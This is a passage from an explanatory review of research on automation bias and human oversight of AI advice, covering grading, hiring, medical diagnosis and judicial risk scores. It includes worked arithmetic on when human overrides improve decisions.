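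| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.386 | 1.586 | +0.302 |
| Too lenient | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.120 (not significant) |

In the headline result, the AI label widened the gap by 22% when the suggestion was too harsh. That figure is the regression estimate, 0.302, divided by the gap under the colleague's label, 1.386. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The estimate rises to 0.264 after adjusting for the teachers' subjects and counties, and to about 0.3 after also adjusting for age, education, experience and how leniently they usually mark. Such adjustments are legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but random assignment had already made the groups similar, so the effect could plausibly be closer to 14% than 22%.

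The finding of no effect for lenient marks is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to +0.41, so it includes an effect larger than the one found for harsh marks. The better evidence for an asymmetry is the significant difference between the two situations when both were analysed in a single model.

Much of the error remained under either label, and the label made a modest difference. The harsh suggestion was three points too low, and teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 when it was labeled as an algorithm's. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, we can't tell how much of this error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may also have disagreed that each answer deserved exactly two points, although the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point.

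The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, were confident with technology or taught humanities. It was close to zero among older teachers and those teaching science and mathematics. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, the pattern does not suggest that people comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

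### Deference without a good opinion of the machine

After choosing a mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and whether they understood its reasoning. They rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague, yet left more of its harsh error uncorrected. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average rating was 0.03 for the idea that AI can grade fairly and −1.03 for their willingness to let it grade. The teachers' answers therefore don't show that they deferred because they thought the AI was objective.

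Goulas and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the effect to the algorithm's perceived competence. They estimate that ratings of ability account for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or about 73%, and that ratings of responsibility account for nearly half. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. This kind of estimate multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's association with the gap. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's, so the label's effect on the rating should be negative. The product can then be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error uncorrected, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds may have changed the sign, but the ratings are weak evidence anyway, because teachers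 gave them after marking and may have been justifying their marks.

Another possible explanation is that teachers interpret a harsh mark differently depending on who gave it. They may think a colleague who marks too low is tired or strict, but that an algorithm's low mark follows a rule they overlooked. Consistent with this, teachers' opinion of the colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but their opinion of the algorithm did not. One teacher commented that AI "lacks emotional flexibility" but is fair and accurate in science subjects, which is close to the assumed division of roles. Yet the science and mathematics teachers showed little sign of deferring to the label.

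The task was artificially easy because the list of correct answers made the fair mark almost obvious. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the label. In ordinary marking, uncertainty and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested both explanations in one experiment. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and said whether the AI's figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so that they knew which were wrong.

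They randomly varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

Having to type in the correct figure changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. People rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as the effort-saving explanation predicts, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors.

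The strongest predictor of missed errors was a person's attitude to AI. People who had expressed more favourable views in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had attitude data for only 1,230 participants (44%) and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their performance.

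The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If scepticism raised both the share of errors caught and the share of correct figures rejected by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points when four figures in seven were wrong. It would fall by 8 points when only one in ten was wrong. An employer who chose sceptical reviewers for a very accurate system might get worse decisions.

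Seeing the AI fail on the first three tables did not affect later performance, unlike in Dietvorst's experiments. People in Beck's experiment were checking the AI, not choosing between it and a human forecaster, and three tables may have been too few to change their minds. The bonus did not improve performance either. Knowledge mattered a great deal, because distrusting the AI does not help reviewers find errors they don't know how to recognise. People in the experiment caught 82% of errors that looked like a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

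### How a model enlarges a small bias

In these experiments, an AI's error affects a single decision. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked whether a bias can pass from people to a model and then to other people.

The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the session, when the figure was almost 57%, and it faded with practice. The researchers then trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, also evenly split. It classified 65% of them as more sad.

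A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40 of 100 sets are plainly sad, 40 are plainly happy and 20 are too close to call. People judge the plain ones correctly and call the close ones "more sad" 60% of the time, so they answer "more sad" 40 + 12 = 52 times. A network trained to match people's answers does best on the close sets by always answering "more sad", which matches 60% of people's answers. Randomly copying their 60:40 split would match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The network therefore answers "more sad" 40 + 20 = 60 times, and a bias of 2 percentage points becomes one of 10.

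This effect grows as the answers become noisier, because the pictures are then less useful for predicting them. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on different sets of answers.

| Answers used for training | Bias in those answers | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, slightly altered towards "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
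| People's answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly tilted towards "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last case the network called every set "more sad". Since the answers were unrelated to the faces, the only pattern it could learn was their slight tilt toward "more sad". An employer that trains a model on managers' inconsistent decisions could have the same problem. Formulas can beat experts because they average out inconsistency, but the same averaging can turn a slight preference shared by the managers into a firm rule.

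### How people learned the model's bias

Glickman and Sharot next had 50 new people judge faces, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the figure averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

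When other participants worked with answers from people instead of the network, their judgements did not become significantly more biased. People's answers were less biased than the network's, so the researchers also switched the labels to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source.

| Answers came from | Participants thought they came from | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
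|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants changed their answers about 32% of the time when they thought they disagreed with an AI, whether or not it was really an AI. How often they immediately deferred therefore depended mostly on the label. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers, and the label affected it only over time. Participants picked up some of a biased AI's bias even when they thought it was a person.

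Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that people who think an AI is better than they are can be updating their beliefs rationally when they learn its bias. They describe the process as a feedback loop, but this experiment followed the bias only from people to a network and then to other people. The researchers did not train a second network on those people's biased answers, so the claim that the bias would keep growing in a decision loop is an inference. The bias could also shrink if correct outcomes entered the training data.

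People can also pick up good judgement from an algorithm in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and again answered before seeing an algorithm's estimate. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An algorithm that was always right reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers' measures showed equal influence.

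Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers. Participants were shown six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. The researchers tested people soon after they had seen the images and do not know how long the effect lasts.

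### Biased recommendations in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with shortlists. They had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The researchers included a fifth, plainly unqualified candidate to hide the purpose of the study and identify participants who were not paying attention.

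Participants first chose without help and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models and created an equally strong version in the other direction. There were only four qualified candidates for three places, so participants had to choose more from one group than from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

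| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favouring White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favouring the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices matched them almost exactly. The widely reported figure of 90% comes from this result. It is the chance that two of the three candidates chosen were White, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. At that rate, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each equally qualified candidate from the other group had about 55%. Without any preference, every qualified candidate would have had a 75% chance, so the other group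 was still at a large disadvantage.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single CV showed that a recommendation was wrong. A reviewer could defend each choice, and the bias would become visible only across many of them. With Skitka's gauges and the teachers' list of correct answers, by contrast, the evidence that the machine was wrong was on the screen. Most recruiters, like Wilson's participants, see a handful of applicants at a time and have no exact measure of merit.

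A low opinion of the AI did not fully protect people from its bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory, but like the teachers' ratings, the comparisons suggest that asking reviewers what they think of an AI is a poor way to measure its influence on them.

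Without the AI, participants chose the two groups at roughly equal rates, so the disparity came from the biased recommendations and not, as is usually assumed, from the people. This does not prove that human hiring is fair, because the participants were online volunteers who may have been more careful about race in a study than recruiters are at work. The experiment also did not test biased advice from a person, so it cannot show how much of the influence came from the AI label. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says the results have a "bright side", because people who follow well-designed recommendations are more likely to decide without bias.

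### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

People who learn a bias from an AI may keep that bias after they stop using the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a fictitious disease. Participants saw images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half learned that mostly dark cells meant the disease was present, and the other half learned the opposite rule. For simplicity, the description that follows uses the first rule.

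A simulated AI labelled each image positive or negative. It was right on every type of image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled positive. The images were fairly easy to judge, and participants working alone made few mistakes even on this type. In the first experiment, people with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten images of this type, compared with 0.69 for people without it.

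The second and third experiments added a phase in which people who had used the AI worked alone. The table gives the error rates for the images that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

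People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also showed its bias on images that the AI had never labelled, which were half dark and half light and so had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had started alone. Practising alone first did not protect people from the bias. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% as soon as they started working with the AI.

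Afterwards, 58% of the AI-assisted participants in the second experiment and 80.7% of all participants in the third said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Some of them may therefore have shown strong automation bias, though people who noticed some errors may have missed others. In the first two experiments, people who copied more of the AI's errors also rated it as more accurate and helpful, which fits the overtrust account. But they gave these ratings after the task, and those who had copied the AI had less reason to notice its mistakes. There was no such relation in the third experiment.

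Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may have been slow to pay attention again once they had to work alone, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The spread of the bias to the half-and-half images supports the second explanation, since inattention alone would not push people's guesses in one direction. Learning such a rule is somewhat reasonable when the disease is fictitious and the AI seems to know about it. A real doctor would have training to weigh against the AI's advice, but would also use the system for far longer than one session.

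There is some sign of similar learning in practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the criteria behind the predictions. In their own experiments, Vicente and Matute found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired, though people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

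### Advice that goes against a stereotype

An AI can also push people away from a bias they already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Each trait had a rating from earlier research for how strongly people associate it with men or with women. The researchers measured stereotyping as the difference between the average ratings of the traits chosen for men and for women.

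Participants first worked alone and chose somewhat stereotyped traits. They then judged new faces with two traits highlighted, supposedly by an AI. When the highlighted traits matched the stereotypes, participants' choices became more stereotyped. When the AI highlighted typically male traits for women and typically female traits for men, participants' bias reversed.

The stereotyped advice seemed to have more influence. In the first experiment, the bias in participants' choices was 37% as large as the bias in the advice when the advice matched stereotypes, and 21% as large when it opposed them. In a replication, the figures were 46% and 29%. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice influences people less when it challenges stereotypes.

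The difference may partly reflect participants' original bias. Let b be that bias and s the shift caused by the advice, both measured as a share of the bias in the advice. Stereotyped advice adds to the original bias, giving b + s, while opposing advice must first cancel it, giving s − b. If b is 8% and s is 29%, the results are 37% and 21%, as in the first experiment, even though both kinds of advice moved people equally far. How often people accepted each recommendation is better evidence of resistance. For women's faces, they accepted stereotyped and opposing traits about equally often, but for men's faces they were less willing to accept typically female traits.

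In two more experiments, the researchers replaced the highlighted traits with short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They chose the traits each description had to include. The descriptions again increased or reversed people's stereotyping, and opposing advice was more persuasive when it came with the model's explanation.

None of these judgements had a right answer, because nobody can read a stranger's character from a photograph. People who had switched to choosing typically female traits for men were no more accurate than before and were still judging strangers by their sex.

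## Pooled results on humans and AI deciding together

If a person and an AI make different mistakes, the two together could in principle decide better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how often this complementarity occurs. They pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

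They used Hedges' g to put very different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). To benefit from using only the stronger partner, an employer would have to know in advance which one that was.

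| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments on different tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI (73%). People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision.

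The average is a poor guide to any single system, because nearly all of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The 0.64 may also be too high, because researchers seem to have been more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. There was no sign of similar publication bias in the results behind the −0.23.

### Newer pooled results

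Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, mainly systems that produce text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

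The second figure depends on only 171 comparisons, about 9% of the total, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments weakened it to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI from another company found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in samples of 30 papers, but the researchers did the human checks themselves, and those checks were small.

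The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to establish a benefit. A newer analysis found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts, but this is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, which weakens the case for making them judge first as a form of cognitive forcing.

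### When an override helps

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A human reviewer overrides it in 15 cases, including 6 of its 10 errors. Those 6 decisions become right, but the other 9 become wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 87.

More generally, let n be the number of overrides and k the number in which the AI was wrong. The reviewer corrects k decisions and spoils n − k, so

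change in right decisions = k − (n − k) = 2k − n

This is positive only if k is more than half of n, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden advice was wrong. With 15 overrides, the reviewer needed to be right in at least 8.

The AI's accuracy does not appear in this rule, but it affects how hard the rule is to satisfy. Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right advice that the reviewer overrides. The reviewer helps when c × e > f × (1 − e), or

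c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

In the example, e is 10%, so the reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. The actual ratio is 60% to 10%, or 6. If the AI were right in only 80 cases, the required ratio would be 4, and the same reviewer would catch 12 errors, spoil 8 right answers and raise the total to 84. If the AI were right in 99 cases, the required ratio would be 99. A reviewer can go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves, without becoming less skilled or careful. The better AI is still worth having, since the reviewer ends up with 87 right decisions when the AI is right in 90 cases and 84 when it is right in 80.

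The rule counts all errors equally. Suppose instead that a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, and that every override changes an all-clear into treatment. The 6 corrections then prevent as much harm as 24 false alarms would cause, and the review adds only 9 false alarms, so it is worthwhile. At that ratio, overriding helps if more than a fifth of the overridden advice was wrong. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so overriding may not help even if more than half of the overridden advice was wrong.

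*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a formal version of the rule. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always matches any answer they share, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the AI advice the person overrides is wrong. The paper also analyses seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's and then decided. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers cases in which the doctor disagreed with the AI and kept the original answer.

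| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Share of overridden advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart rhythms, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee injuries, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
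| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The pair did better than either partner alone only in the last three tasks, where the share was above half. These were also the tasks in which doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays.

In the other four tasks, Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that under-reliance on the AI was the main problem. Doctors whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong one only 9% to 15% of the time, while doctors whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's correction 59% to 84% of the time. The paper instead describes these tasks as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

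### What the advice adds

Counting overrides shows whether a pair succeeded, but not why. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a mathematical model of the causes. They split the benefit of AI advice, compared with the person deciding alone, into two parts:

benefit = value of what the advice adds − loss from misusing it

The first part is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get by combining the advice with what the person already knows. It can be large even if neither partner is much use alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, either alone would flag 70 sick people and 999 healthy ones, so a flagged person has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which is too low for a doctor to reasonably treat.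 If their errors are independent, both will flag 49 sick people and about 10 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill, and a doctor could reasonably treat them.

An AI's advice adds little if it mostly relies on evidence the person already has. Amin and colleagues use "overlap" to mean the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Overlap also causes correlation neglect, the kind of misuse they study, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. For example, a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and the AI flags it because of the same test. If the doctor takes the AI's flag as confirmation, they count the test twice.

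To see how these effects combine, suppose that the task is to estimate a quantity and that we measure error by the average squared distance from the truth. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h the precision of the person's evidence, a that of the AI's, and s the overlap. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is higher for better evidence.) The errors are

- person alone: 1 ÷ (p + h)
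- AI alone: 1 ÷ (p + a)
- person with AI advice: 1 ÷ (p + h + a) + 2sa ÷ (p + h + a)²

The first term in the last line is the error the person would have if the two sets of evidence were separate. The second is the error added by the overlap. The table shows the errors when p and h are both 1 and the overlap is two thirds.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
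|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.510 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call these three outcomes impairment, complementarity and automation. The weak AI makes the person worse because it mostly repeats evidence the person already has, which the person then counts twice. The moderately strong AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. The strongest AI still helps the person, but the person misuses its advice, so the pair does worse than the AI alone.

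If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps. With the values in the table, the pair can never be best once the overlap exceeds 75%. If the person allowed correctly for the overlap, seeing the advice would never make their decisions worse, and the AI alone would never be a better choice than the pair.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This follows from the assumption that people will keep double-counting in the same way, by treating shared evidence as new. The model covers no other kind of misuse, but the doctors in Campagner's data more often made the opposite mistake of giving the AI too little weight.

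### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) found experimental evidence of that opposite mistake in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid people online to classify statements as true or false and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were well calibrated, so anyone who followed the AI on statements it rated 95% likely to be true would have been right about 95% of the time. But when the AI was confident, participants were significantly less accurate than if they had followed it.

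Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own impressions. Distrust of the AI therefore explains little of the problem, and telling people how accurate the AI is might not solve it. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, though this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. These findings are compatible because someone can look at a statement less carefully and still put too much faith in what they noticed.

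Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to work out who should decide which cases. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass the uncertain cases to people along with its estimate. They tested this and four other arrangements in a second experiment, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted.

Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. People and the AI both contributed, but by deciding different cases rather than deciding the same cases together. When a person had to make every decision, showing the AI's estimates did improve accuracy, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as exact probabilities.

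The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still pass some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They did not run a new experiment to make this estimate, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers, who might add more.

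### The dispute over doctors reviewing medical AI

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, applied this kind of evidence to medicine in the journal JAMA. In the article's opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors working with or without AI in five mental tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

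They argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at these tasks, and that the gap will probably widen. They also argue that where AI is consistently better than people, it performs better alone than with their help. They conclude that doctors who review the AI's decisions to correct its errors will tend to make those decisions worse.

To support the second premise, they cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a review of 52 clinical studies, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They blame the results on algorithm aversion, which they consider strongest among highly trained experts, and on doctors losing skills they no longer practise. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in some clinical settings by 2030, but acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health,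 an online medical company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

The pooled results support the second premise on average, but they do not show that it holds for every task. The rare-disease example shows how a reviewer with independent evidence could improve on a better AI. *human ai collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* cites a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved generative AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The fact-checking experiment also suggests an intermediate policy, in which doctors leave the confident cases to the AI and decide the uncertain ones.

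One reply is that doctors have information that the AI lacks. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has assembled the relevant facts. But patients often do not know which facts matter, so he argues that doctors have to draw them out. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary.

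In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do. They also cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the same patients and made worse recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its recommendations. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the doctors may not have read what the AI recommended. Wachter now expects AI to learn to assemble the facts of a messy case as well.

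Other information may never reach the record. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in intensive care, recalls in Advisory Board (2026) several patients whose scans and scores showed no change. Ackerson sensed that something was wrong, acted on it and believes that the outcomes would otherwise have been different. But the rule for overrides depends on how often such instincts are right, and memories like these cannot show that. If a doctor can put the observation into words, the AI could also take it into account, so the doctor would be needed to observe but not necessarily to decide.

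Another reply is that the studies measure the wrong thing. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* notes that many of them evaluate separate steps, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That is a good reason to measure patients' health before removing doctors, and equally before claiming that having doctors review AI makes patients safer.

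Review also serves purposes other than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI may become better at diagnosis. They argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that someone must answer for the choice. A frail patient may prefer to avoid an operation that the guidelines recommend. If the doctor overrides the AI to respect that preference, a study that marks decisions against guidelines would count the override as an error.

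Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that whatever else doctors contribute has to outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping them involved. The reviewer who lowered the total from 90 to 87 added three wrong decisions in every 100. On accountability, Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician owns a decision only by still reasoning about it and having a stake in the outcome, so a doctor who approves recommendations without reading them would not own those decisions.

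## Records from systems in use

A court or hospital usually knows which AI recommendations a reviewer rejected, but not which ones were wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 94 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers each accept 95 of its recommendations. One rejects five of the six wrong recommendations, which leaves 99 right decisions. The other rejects five right ones, which leaves 89. A manager who sees only the 95% acceptance rate can't tell which reviewer is catching the AI's errors.

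A change in the acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 80% to 95%, the AI may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Outside pressure can also change the rate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that US bail judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends) changed little.

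### Outcomes that nobody records

Outcomes would show whether an acceptance rate reflects sound advice or over-reliance, but many organisations record them for only some decisions. A bail judge who releases a defendant can find out whether that person came back to court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have come back. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

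Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and detains 20. Of the 80, 12 commit misconduct, so the court's records show a rate of 15%. If 10 of the 20 detained defendants would also have committed misconduct, following the algorithm would have produced a rate of 22%. In that case, the records make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judge corrected some of its mistakes. But if none of the 20 would have committed misconduct, the detentions prevented none, and following the algorithm would have produced a rate of 12%.

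The missing outcomes can make the records almost useless on their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. To get a narrower range, researchers need something extra, such as a sharp cut-off in the scores, random assignment or a fault in the software.

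### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, mainly to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. Judges kept the final say, and according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

The scores still affected sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for diversion, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Across all nonviolent offenders, sentences became shorter for those with low scores and longer for those with high scores, so total incarceration stayed the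 same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous offenders. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

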